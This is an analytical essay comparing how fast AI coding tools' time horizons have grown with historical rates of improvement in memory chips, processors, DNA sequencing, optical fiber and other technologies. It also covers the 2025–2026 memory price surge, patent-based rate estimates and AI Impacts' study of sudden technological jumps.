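These figures come from Ma and Patterson's list of the maximum for each generation. Half of the doublings in capacity came from using more dies and half from using denser ones. Capacity and speed grew by the same factor, so reading a full stack once still takes roughly 34 milliseconds, about as long as in 2013. A model that fills its HBM and reads all of it for every token can now be 16 times as large as in 2013, but it would still be limited to about 30 tokens a second when serving a single user.

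HBM has not lowered the price per bit either. Each die in the stack takes as much silicon and printing as one sold separately, and a tall stack is harder to assemble. Using a 2024 analysts' report, Ma and Patterson put the price per gigabyte of an HBM stack in 2025 at 1.35 times its 2023 level, though the last part of that rise was presumably a forecast. The price of DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, fell to 0.54 times its 2022 level by 2025. Ma and Patterson think the two prices will keep diverging in the long run, despite what happened to all memory prices in 2026.

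### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices had risen before. In McCallum's data, the price of a gigabyte almost tripled between January 1987 and April 1989, from $176,167 to $504,833, then fell 79% in nine months. It also rose about 2.5-fold between June 2016 and March 2018, but by July 2019 a 16-gigabyte set of memory cost $44.99, the same as three years earlier. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* explains that high prices usually lead customers to buy less and suppliers to build more until the market balances. It argues that this shortage is different because the companies filling AI data centers care more about getting memory than about its price.

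In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly planned to take up to 900,000 wafers a month from Samsung and SK Hynix, as much as 40% of the world's DRAM, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional*. Manufacturers were also moving production from memory for phones and PCs to HBM and server memory. VnExpress' *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold* reports that in December the American manufacturer Micron decided to close its consumer brand Crucial after 29 years. Many of McCallum's prices from the early 2000s come from Crucial's advertisements.

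TechSpot, citing charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, reported that by August 2026 a unit of memory cost as much as it had in 2007. In McCallum's series, prices during 2007 ranged from $82 down to $24 a gigabyte. Even the lowest is 11 times the November 2022 price of $2.15.

Sales figures also suggest that memory prices have risen. Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to estimates by the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold (4.69 divided by 1.04). A shift towards expensive products such as HBM may explain some of this increase, but higher prices must explain most of it.

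Prices were still rising at the end of the year, though more slowly. The market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash in the fourth quarter, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). According to the same forecast, reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, increases slowed partly because long-term contracts limited how far some server prices could rise and phone memory had already had its largest increases. Even as price increases slowed, industry sources expected supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the following two to three quarters, according to Han (2026) in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*.

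TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027 but more slowly, with possibly no change in the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, its quarterly ranges imply a rise of 8% to 31% over the year. TrendForce puts the price of HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, so a full 64-gigabyte stack would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,800.

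These prices also distort measures of AI investment. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while that spending grows by 50%. Spending on memory would then more than double and spending on everything else would fall by about 9%, so the 50% larger budget would buy much less than 50% more computing.

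Memory technology kept improving throughout this period. HBM4 dies hold a third more data than those of the previous generation, and flash makers kept adding layers. But the price buyers pay also depends on demand from other buyers. The largest DRAM chips in common use grew from about 1 gigabit in 2007 to 32 gigabits in 2026, yet by August 2026 the price per bit was back at its 2007 level.

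## How fast technologies usually improve

The number of transistors on a processor chip doubled about every two years for half a century, and the price of memory halved about every 19 months for four decades. Most technologies have never improved that fast. In the largest set of direct measurements, the median technology took almost five years to double its performance, and the slowest took decades.

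### Thirty measured technologies

The best-known measurements come from *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014), which compares 28 technological domains. A domain is a group of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge, so copper telephone wire and optical cable are separate domains, though both carry messages.

For each domain, the researchers needed a measure of how well a product does its job. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, explain that this measure should include whatever affects people's decision to buy, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. The researchers then kept only products that beat every earlier one, so mediocre products that stayed on sale don't lower the measured rate of improvement. METR similarly fits its trend to the leading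 AI models.

The rates in this survey run from about 3% to 65% a year, but these percentages aren't ordinary annual growth. Benson and Magee write performance q at time t as

q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

and the percentages are values of k, the slope of the natural logarithm of performance. It works like a rate of interest that a bank adds continuously, so that interest earns interest within the year. The conversions are

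annual factor = e^k, and doubling time in years = 0.693 / k.

For slow technologies the difference hardly matters, since a k of 3% means 3.05% growth a year, but a k of 65% means 92%. The table converts the rates of ten domains from *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which adds magnetic materials and hybrid corn to the original 28 domains.

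| Technology | Measure | Data from | k | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | data rate × distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.92 | 13 months |
| Wireless telecommunications | data rate | 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 1.66 | 17 months |
| MRI scanners | resolution, per second and dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.61 | 18 months |
| Memory chips | transistors per die | 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 1.54 | 19 months |
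| Processor chips | transistors per die | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1.44 | 23 months |
| LED lamps | light per lamp | 1972–2009 | 0.362 | 1.44 | 23 months |
| Hard disks | bits per cubic centimeter | 1970–2003 | 0.319 | 1.38 | 26 months |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 1.10 | 7 years |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 1.07 | 10 years |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 1.03 | 22 years |

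Memory chips rank fourth of the 30 technologies and processors seventh. Industrial 3D printers, CT scanners and LED lamps improved at almost the same rate as processors, so the pace described by Moore's law is fast but not unique. Hybrid corn ranks last, and its yield would take 58 years to double.

In the same unit, a time horizon that doubles every seven months has a k of 1.19, and one that doubles every 3.6 months has a k of 2.31. Doubling k halves the doubling time. METR's original estimate for AI is almost twice the rate of optical telecommunications, the fastest measured domain, and AI's newest rate is 3.5 times that of optical telecommunications.

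Some of the domains rank as fast partly because of how their progress is measured. The measure for optical telecommunications multiplies data rate by distance and divides by cost, so it combines three kinds of progress. Among measures of a single quantity, the data rate of wireless links improved fastest, doubling every 17 months. The data are also limited, with 398 observations across all 30 domains and only six for MRI. The genome sequencing data end in 2004, before the technology's fastest period of improvement.

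Still, the choice of measure seems to matter fairly little. Magee and colleagues tried 73 measures across their 28 domains, and the rates differed widely between domains but not between measures of the same domain. In all 28 domains, the logarithm of performance closely followed a straight line over time, so improvement is normally exponential, even when it is slow.

### Prices and changes of pace

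A second survey, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), collected inflation-adjusted costs per unit for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminum to transistors and DRAM. Costs fell roughly exponentially for many of them, and information technology followed the same kind of curve but faster. The paper quotes Bill Gates as saying that information technology has spoiled people and that exponential improvement is rare, but its data contradict the claim that such improvement is rare. Production also grew exponentially for almost every technology, which makes it hard to tell whether costs fell because time passed or because manufacturers gained experience.

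The 62 series aren't a random sample. Nagy and colleagues took every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, for a unit that stayed the same. This rule excludes products that failed after five years, and it would also exclude AI coding tools, because METR's data on time horizons cover less than eight years. Long records also average out short bursts, such as the 33-fold fall in memory prices between 1996 and 1998. A rate that AI has sustained for two or three years may therefore look more exceptional compared with the long-run rates in these surveys than with each technology's best two or three years.

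Some technologies don't get cheaper at all. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which mainly uses 53 similar series to test forecasts, compares three ways of producing energy. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. Solar modules fell from $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013. After inflation, that is a 2,330-fold fall, but over 57 years the price halved only every five years on average.

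A single rate for each technology can also hide changes in how fast it improves. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six long data series on storing, sending and processing information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. The doubling time became shorter in all six, and statistical tests rejected a constant rate. Each series combines several technologies. The storage series, for example, goes from punch cards to tape and then to magnetic and optical disks.

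Triulzi and Magee treat electrical and optical telecommunications as separate domains, and comparing them suggests how switching to a new technology speeds up a series. Electrical telecommunications doubled their data rate per dollar about every five years between 1858 and 1983. Their optical successor doubled every 13 months, though its measure also counts distance. AI's acceleration from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months therefore has precedents, but it took a few years, while the older series sped up over a century.

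### Estimating rates from patents

Most technologies have no measured record of improvement, including software, the technology closest to AI coding tools. Anuraag Singh, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software's long-run performance. To try to fill the gap, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains and estimated a rate of improvement for each in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*.

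The sorting works because examiners classify each patent under both a US system and an international one. Milling machine patents, for instance, are those that fall under both US class 409 and international class B23C. The researchers then use citations to measure how central each patent is. Every patent lists earlier patents that it builds on, so patents form a network. A patent is central if many of the chains of citations from old patents to new ones run through it. Because a patent's age and field affect the number of chains, the researchers compare this number with those in 1,000 randomly rewired networks and then rank the patent against others filed in the same year.

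A domain's score is the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite. Presumably, a technology that builds on widely used ideas benefits when people elsewhere improve them. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) fitted a curve to the 30 measured domains to turn scores into rates in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*. They repeatedly fitted it to a random half of the domains and tested it on the other half. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in measured rates.

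The estimates run from 1.9% a year, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for software that manages networks of client and server computers. These are again values of k. The preprint's tables label them "percentage change per annum", which sounds like ordinary growth, but its first equation defines k as a logarithmic slope, and the method was also fitted to measured slopes. The two readings give very different growth rates for the fastest technologies.

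| Rate as stated | Annual factor if it is k | Doubling time | Annual factor if it were ordinary growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 1.02 | 36 years | 1.02 | 37 years |
| 25% | 1.28 | 33 months | 1.25 | 37 months |
| 36.5% (chips) | 1.44 | 23 months | 1.37 | 27 months |
| 216% | 8.7 | 3.9 months | 3.2 | 7.2 months |
| 228.8% | 9.9 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 7.0 months |

By coincidence, the last row matches the newest doubling time for AI time horizons when read correctly and METR's original doubling time when misread.

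The 216% comes from the version Singh and colleagues published in 2021. Its fastest-improving domain is also different, "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels", and its minimum is 2%. The change from 228.8% to 216% wasn't a change of unit, because 228.8% converted to ordinary growth would be 886%. MIT News also gives 42% as the rate for chips, though its picture caption still has the preprint's 36.5%. The 42% may be a revised estimate, or it may be ordinary growth, since doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year.

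Both versions rank software as improving fastest. According to MIT News, more than 80% of technology domains improve by less than 25% a year, so their performance takes over 33 months to double. Most of the domains that improve faster than chips are software and algorithms. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of how fast it improved.

I don't think these estimates are reliable enough to refute the claim that nothing has ever improved as fast as AI coding tools, even though they imply that network software was already doing so. The highest rate anyone measured among the 30 domains is 65%, so a figure of 228.8% lies far outside the data behind the method.

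The estimated rate rises steeply with centrality. In Triulzi and Magee's figures, each extra 0.1 of centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the rate by nearly 1.9. The most central of their 30 domains, electronic computation, scores 0.78. If Singh and colleagues used the same curve, a domain would need a score of about 0.91 to get an estimate of 228.8%.

Electronic computation is also the measured domain most like software, and the method overestimates how fast it improves. The patents imply a rate of 102%, or a doubling every eight months, but the measured rate is 33%, or a doubling every 25 months. If the method overestimated the top software domain by the same factor, that domain's performance would double about every 11 months, which is slower than AI on either of METR's figures. The method can also underestimate, as it does for optical telecommunications, where it gives 38% and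 the measured rate is 65%. The patents are reasonable evidence that software tends to improve faster than most technologies, but weak evidence of how much faster.

### Why some technologies improve faster

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) traces differences in how fast technologies improve to how a product's parts depend on one another. In the paper's model, inventors pick a part at random and try a new version, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. They keep the new version only if the total cost of all the affected parts falls.

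Suppose that a part can cost anything from 0 to 1 and that inventors have already got every part down to 0.1. A random new version of a part that affects no other part has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If the change also affects a second part, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2 to be an improvement, which happens 2% of the time. With three parts the chance is 0.45%. Improvements are therefore harder to find when more parts affect one another, and this disadvantage grows as the product gets cheaper.

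Over many attempts, the cost in this model becomes proportional to

attempts^(−1/(γd))

where d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and γ is how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ at 1, making a thousand times as many attempts cuts the cost about 1,000-fold if d is 1 but only tenfold if d is 3. The total number of parts makes no difference to the long-run rate. When d is 3, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, which is a typical result in studies of Wright's law and the same as Irwin and Klenow's estimate for DRAM.

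In real products, some parts are more entangled than others. The slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost and slows the improvement of the whole product. If there is only one such part, progress comes in rare, large jumps, but if many similar parts share the cost, their jumps average out and progress is steady. That may be one reason chips, which repeat a few small structures billions of times, followed such a smooth trend.

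This model relates cost to the number of attempts, so it doesn't explain why performance grows exponentially with time. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, add a shared pool of technical ideas that grows as inventors combine existing ideas into new ones. In their simulation, each idea gets on average one chance per step to combine with another. If a quarter of these combinations work, each pair of ideas produces a quarter of a new idea on average, so the pool grows by an eighth per step. This growth is exponential because the number of new ideas is proportional to the number already in the pool.

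Inventors can exhaust the pool, however. If they can use each basic idea only once in a combination, five basic ideas allow 31 combinations, while 20 allow more than a million. Simulations kept stalling when they began with five basic ideas and science added new ones slowly, and their pools grew less than half as fast.

Every technology draws on the same pool, but some can use it better. Basnet and Magee express this as

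k = K × A / d

where K is the growth rate of the pool and d again counts the parts that a change affects. A describes how strongly performance responds to a key design variable, usually size. For example, the capacity of a blast furnace grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface. Capacity per dollar is therefore proportional to the furnace's width, so A is 1, and a furnace 10% wider is about 10% better.

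For chips, the key variable is the size of the smallest features. Making them 10% smaller fits about 23% more transistors into the same area, and each can switch about 11% faster, so the chip can do about 37% more calculations per second. A is therefore 3. But the faster switching depended on Dennard scaling. When clock speeds stopped rising, A for this measure would have dropped to about 2, which on its own would slow improvement by a third.

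The other term, d, helps explain why machines that carry power improve slowly. To keep a motor or an engine light, designers make single parts do several jobs, so changing one part affects several functions. Side effects such as heat and corrosion also link parts that would otherwise be independent. Designers of chips that process information have more freedom, because the signals between parts can be very weak.

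Differences in d probably matter more than differences in A. The fastest of the original 28 domains improved 21 times as fast as the slowest. If A varied only between 1 and 3, as in the examples of the furnace and the chip, d would have to vary about sevenfold to produce that 21-fold difference. Nobody has measured d and A for most of these domains, and Basnet and Magee acknowledge that most of the model's predictions remain untested. In the model, each technology also improves at a constant rate, so the model can fit the accelerating series of Nagy and colleagues only if technologies with a lower d or a higher A keep replacing older ones.

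### Whether software has the same advantages

Software seems to have a low d. Programmers can divide a program into modules that exchange information only in agreed ways, then rewrite one module without touching the rest. Singh and colleagues attribute software's high ranking to this modularity. The parts of a program also don't affect each other through weight or waste heat, and a programmer can test a change in seconds, which makes far more attempts possible than with a blast furnace. Real programs are often less modular, and in an old, tangled one, a small change can break a distant part.

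An AI coding tool is only partly a program of this kind. Its scaffold is ordinary code that developers can change piece by piece, but the model inside it is made of weights that work together. Changing a few weights can affect the model's behavior on many tasks, so by that standard d would be enormous. But developers don't adjust weights by trial and error, as the inventors in McNerney and colleagues' model would. Training calculates which way to move all the weights at once. Developers choose the data, training methods and hardware, and they can test many of these choices separately.

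An equivalent of feature size is harder to find. Training compute is probably the best candidate, because models generally improve as developers use more of it. But smaller transistors were cheaper as well as better, whereas a larger training run costs more unless computing gets cheaper in the meantime. Software's low d gives some reason to expect coding tools to improve faster than motors or batteries. To predict a doubling time from the formula, researchers would also need a value of A for coding tools, and it isn't clear which design variable they should measure.

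## Looking for an earlier technology that was as fast

Triulzi and Magee's data on genome sequencing stop just before the years when it improved fastest. Between July 2007 and July 2011, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $8.9 million to about $10,500. That is an 850-fold fall in four years, or a halving every 4.9 months.

### DNA sequencing

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and sequencing means working out their order. A human genome has about three billion bases, far too many to read at once, so laboratories break the chain into pieces, read each stretch several times and use software to fit the results together.

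The cost record comes from the US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has collected regular reports since 2001 from the sequencing centers it funds. The rates below are calculated from the series in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to July 2007 | $95.3 million to $8.9 million | 11-fold | 20 months |
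| July 2007 to July 2011 | $8.9 million to $10,497 | 850-fold | 4.9 months |
| July 2011 to April 2015 | $10,497 to $4,211 | 2.5-fold | 34 months |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 3.1-fold | 1.8 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 2.6-fold | 60 months |
| Whole series | $95.3 million to $525 | 181,000-fold | 14 months |

For the first six years, the cost of DNA sequencing fell about as fast as the price of memory. At the time, sequencing centers used a method named after the biochemist Frederick Sanger. A lab makes many copies of a piece of DNA, each ending at a random point, and a dye marks the last base of each copy. The shortest copies travel fastest through a thin tube, so the order of colors at the far end gives the order of bases. Each tube handles one piece at a time.

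Massively parallel sequencing replaced it. The lab fixes millions of pieces of DNA to a surface, adds one dyed base to each, photographs the surface and repeats. One round of chemicals and one set of photographs serve every piece, so fitting more pieces on the surface makes each base cheaper to read. Chip makers benefit in the same way when one exposure prints billions of transistors.

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who both worked on NHGRI's sequencing program, attribute most of the fall to new machines. The centers also saved money by working at a large scale, preparing samples better and using fewer chemicals. Once scientists had one good human genome, they could use it as a guide for fitting together the pieces of later ones.

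Bigger budgets weren't the reason. The figures in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* add up to $124 million for the centers in 2007 and $110 million in 2011. Over the same four years, the total amount of DNA they had ever sequenced grew 724-fold, or 9.5 doublings. The cost per genome therefore halved with each doubling of output, whereas the memory makers that Irwin and Klenow studied saved about 20%. (These budgets don't include what the machines' manufacturers spent on developing them.)

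### What the genome figure measures

The cost per genome is an estimate, and few of the centers were sequencing whole human genomes for most of this period. They reported the cost of reading a million bases of the genomes they were working on, including those of chickens, honeybees and sea urchins. NHGRI then multiplied that cost by the size of a human genome and by the number of times a lab needs to read each base for a reliable result. It assumed six times for the Sanger machines, which read 500 to 600 bases in a row, and 30 times for most of the newer ones, which read only 75 to 150.

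Without this allowance, the fall looks even steeper. The cost of reading a million bases dropped from $496 in July 2007 to 12 cents in July 2011, a 4,100-fold drop, or a halving every four months. The cost per genome fell more slowly because the new machines had to read five times as many bases for each genome. The price of an AI token and the price of a finished task differ in the same way.

NHGRI counts labor, chemicals, overhead, initial data processing and a third of each machine's price per year. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods and software, computer equipment, managing individual projects, and all later analysis, including working out what a person's genetic variants mean. Much of that depends on skilled people and ordinary computers, so it probably didn't get cheaper nearly as fast. If so, the total cost of a useful result fell more slowly than the curve.

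The product also changed in 2008, when the figures began to assume that a lab compares its readings with an existing human genome, which is called alignment, instead of assembling a new one from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment."

Part of the 850-fold fall also comes from when NHGRI changed which machines it counted. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025), an article from the leading manufacturer of the newer machines, dates their method to 2005. But NHGRI's cost series covers only Sanger machines until October 2007 and only the newer kind from January 2008. Some of the improvement from earlier years therefore appears all at once, and the cost fell fivefold in the six months to April 2008.

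The period after the switch is a cleaner test because NHGRI assumed 30 readings of each base throughout. From April 2008 to July 2011 the cost fell 129-fold, halving every 5.6 months. That is longer than 4.9 months but shorter than METR's original doubling time for AI time horizons.

### The stall and the latest price

The rapid fall in cost ended abruptly. The cost of sequencing a genome rose by 12% between April and October 2012 and was still around $4,000 at the start of 2015. The threefold drop that year came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, used much the same chemistry as before but ran many machines side by side. Weak competition may have contributed to the stall. Illumina's machines soon dominated production at the centers, and NHGRI stopped collecting figures for two rival types in early 2013.

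NHGRI's series ends in 2022, so newer figures come from companies that sell sequencing machines. In August 2025, Illumina gave a price of around $200 per genome. Its competitor Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgraded machine in October 2026 that it says makes a $60 genome possible. A manufacturer's advertised price may not cover all the costs that NHGRI counts, such as labor and overhead. Even if $60 did cover everything, the cost would have fallen 175-fold since July 2011, halving every 25 months, which is roughly the pace of Moore's law.

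Scientists were making the comparison with Moore's law long before anyone applied it to AI coding tools. In *More than Moore's Mores*, a history of the comparison, November (2018) quotes the geneticist Alan Guttmacher telling a conference in 2009, "We have put Moore's law to shame." He was right about the speed. NHGRI's charts include a line for Moore's law, and if costs had followed it from 2001, a genome would still have cost $3.2 million in July 2011. But he said this only about three years before costs stopped falling. November argues that the comparison also persuaded Americans to be patient with a science whose medical benefits were slow to arrive.

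The sequencing figure is a cost, so it is best compared with the price of a fixed level of AI ability. In the later studies, that price halves every 3.2 to 5.2 months, a range that includes sequencing's 4.9 months. The cost of a genome fell 5.4-fold a year over sequencing's best four years, while Roodman and Bye's figure for AI is 13-fold a year. Their claim that AI holds the record therefore holds against those four years, but not against sequencing's best single year, from October 2007 to October 2008, when the cost fell 21-fold, though that year includes the change of machines.

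### Optical fiber

Optical telecommunications was the fastest-improving domain in Triulzi and Magee's survey. Its data rate multiplied by distance, per dollar, doubled every 13 months for 14 years. Engineers multiply rate by distance because one can be traded for the other. A pulse of light spreads out as it travels, so a longer fiber needs wider gaps between pulses, which lowers the data rate.

By this combined measure, fiber was at first only about 1.6 times better than copper. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), the best copper cable system of 1975 carried 274 million bits a second but needed a repeater, a device that renews the signal, about every kilometer. The first commercial fiber system carried only 45 million bits a second, but its repeaters could be up to 10 kilometers apart. Multiplying rate by distance gives 274 for copper and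 450 for fiber. The bigger change was in the rate of improvement. In the copper era, the measure had grown by about 11% a year, doubling every six or seven years.

Whether fiber counts as a break in the trend depends on the curve that one draws through the earlier data. If progress before fiber was growing by a constant percentage, fiber arrived 27 years early. AI Impacts prefers a curve on which the percentage itself has been rising since 1840, and on that curve nothing arrived as much as ten years early. (The organization has warned since 2023 that its telecommunications data contain uncorrected errors, though it thinks this conclusion holds.)

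The capacity of cables under the Atlantic grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that the dot-com boom caused the burst, because telecommunications companies invested heavily and built more than their customers needed. If so, the burst reflects higher spending as well as better cable. The ranking below uses the growth in capacity per dollar over 14 years, which is a fairer measure of the technology.

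### Sixty-five years of brighter light

Among these records, the peak intensity of artificial light grew fast for the longest time. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of AI Impacts' research on sudden technological change, reports that the record grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s. Argon flashes, in which an explosion makes argon gas glow, arrived in 1943. Over the next 65 years the record grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because lasers became more intense. At that rate it doubled every 13 months, about 60 times in all.

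No processor or memory chip comes close to 60 doublings. But a few laboratory instruments set that record, and their light is extremely intense only for an instant and over a tiny spot. Chips had to improve while factories made them by the million. AI coding tools are closer to chips in this respect, since most of the models METR tests are products people can buy.

### Sudden jumps

A technology can also advance a long way in a single step rather than at a steady rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such steps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It measured how many years early each advance came, compared with the previous rate of progress. Suppose a quantity grew by two units a year until it reached 600, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. Those 200 units would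 have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention came 95 years early.

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump in progress a discontinuity if it is worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and a large one if it is worth at least a hundred. It also judged which discontinuities were robust, meaning they clearly departed from the earlier trend and weren't just irregular points in patchy data. It found 88 discontinuities, but only ten events caused one that was both large and robust.

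| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
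| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
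| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to double in power twice, from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another 11 doublings at once. Grace points to several possible reasons. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The US government spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing the bomb. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers couldn't reach it through a series of slightly better explosives.

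Some of the other jumps happened because a fast-improving technology became eligible for a record. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which was faster than an ocean liner of the time, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range grew, and in 1919 they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The speed record for the crossing then rose about fourfold at once, because it now included 16 years of gains in aircraft speed. Aviation itself had improved more smoothly than the record did.

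Something similar could happen when people judge AI coding tools by whether they can finish a whole project. If a tool is useless until it can complete every step, years of steady improvement would look like a sudden jump in ability.

The size of a jump also depends on which benefit one measures. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so comparing prices might show no jump. The *Great Eastern* was enormous, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years.

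### Why jumps and growth rates answer different questions

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace it equals, so slow technologies can produce large jumps much more easily than fast ones. The best superconductors went from working at about 30 degrees above absolute zero to working at over 90. The temperature only tripled, but the rise would have taken about 140 years at the earlier pace of 0.41 degrees a year. The smallest jump AI Impacts counts is ten years of progress. AI time horizons doubled every seven months on METR's first estimate, so ten years of progress would be about 17 doublings, and a single model would have to handle tasks about 145,000 times as long as its predecessor could.

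DNA sequencing shows how much the two measures can differ. It improved faster from 2007 to 2011 than in any other four years of its history, but by AI Impacts' method that period contained no discontinuity. The largest fall in cost in any quarter was 2.3-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the rate before July 2007. Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and started the present wave of AI, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

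The most obvious criticism of the study is that its cases weren't a fair sample. AI Impacts searched for advances that looked abrupt, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then measured them. It found a large, robust jump in 32% of its trends, but this is weak evidence of how often an ordinary technology jumps, and the organization treats the figure as a loose upper limit. The results also depend on judgments about each trend. If the percentage growth rate of ship size was already rising, as naval records suggest, the *Great Eastern* was about 12 years early instead of 400. Grace expects that further work might change one or two of the ten events but would be surprised if it changed more than three.

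This bias matters less for judging the claim that nothing has ever improved as fast as AI, because one good example can refute that claim, however the example was found. If "fast" means the largest improvement in a single step, nuclear weapons are such an example. But a single step has no doubling time, and most people who compare AI with Moore's law are talking about steady growth.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Land speed records, for example, rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern suggests that a new kind of machine matters more for the rate of progress it makes possible than for its first appearance, which was also true of optical fiber.

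### Ranking the fast runs

The table ranks the steady runs by doubling time, or by halving time for costs and prices. The last two columns show each run's duration and total improvement.

| Run | Doubling time | Duration | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons, March 2025 to November 2026 | 4.2 months | under 2 years | 5 |
| AI time horizons, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3 years | 8 |
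| DNA sequencing cost, 2007 to 2011 | 4.9 months | 4 years | 10 |
| DRAM price, 1996 to 1998 | 5 months | 2 years | 5 |
| AI time horizons, models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 7 years | 13 |
| Processor performance per watt per dollar, 1995 to 2000 | 7 to 8 months | 5 years | 8 |
| Processor performance per dollar, 1995 to 2000 | 10 to 13 months | 5 years | 5 |
| Components on the most complex chips, 1959 to 1975 | 12 months | 16 years | 16 |
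| Flash memory capacity, 1999 to 2007 | 12 months | 8 years | 8 |
| Optical telecommunications, 1988 to 2002 | 13 months | 14 years | 13 |
| Most intense artificial light, from 1943 | 13 months | 65 years | 60 |
| DNA sequencing cost, 2001 to 2022 | 14 months | 21 years | 17 |
| DRAM price, 1970 to 2010 | 19 months | 40 years | 25 |
| Transistors per processor, 1971 to 2024 | 24 months | 53 years | 26 |
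| Hard disks, bits per cubic centimeter, 1970 to 2003 | 26 months | 33 years | 15 |

AI ranks first for speed, and METR's newest fitted estimate of 3.6 months would put it slightly further ahead. But its lead over DNA sequencing, 4.3 months against 4.9, is well within the uncertainty about AI's recent rate. The comparison is also between different quantities, task length for AI and cost for sequencing. AI ranks much lower on duration. Its run has lasted seven years, compared with eight for flash memory and decades for light, memory and processors.

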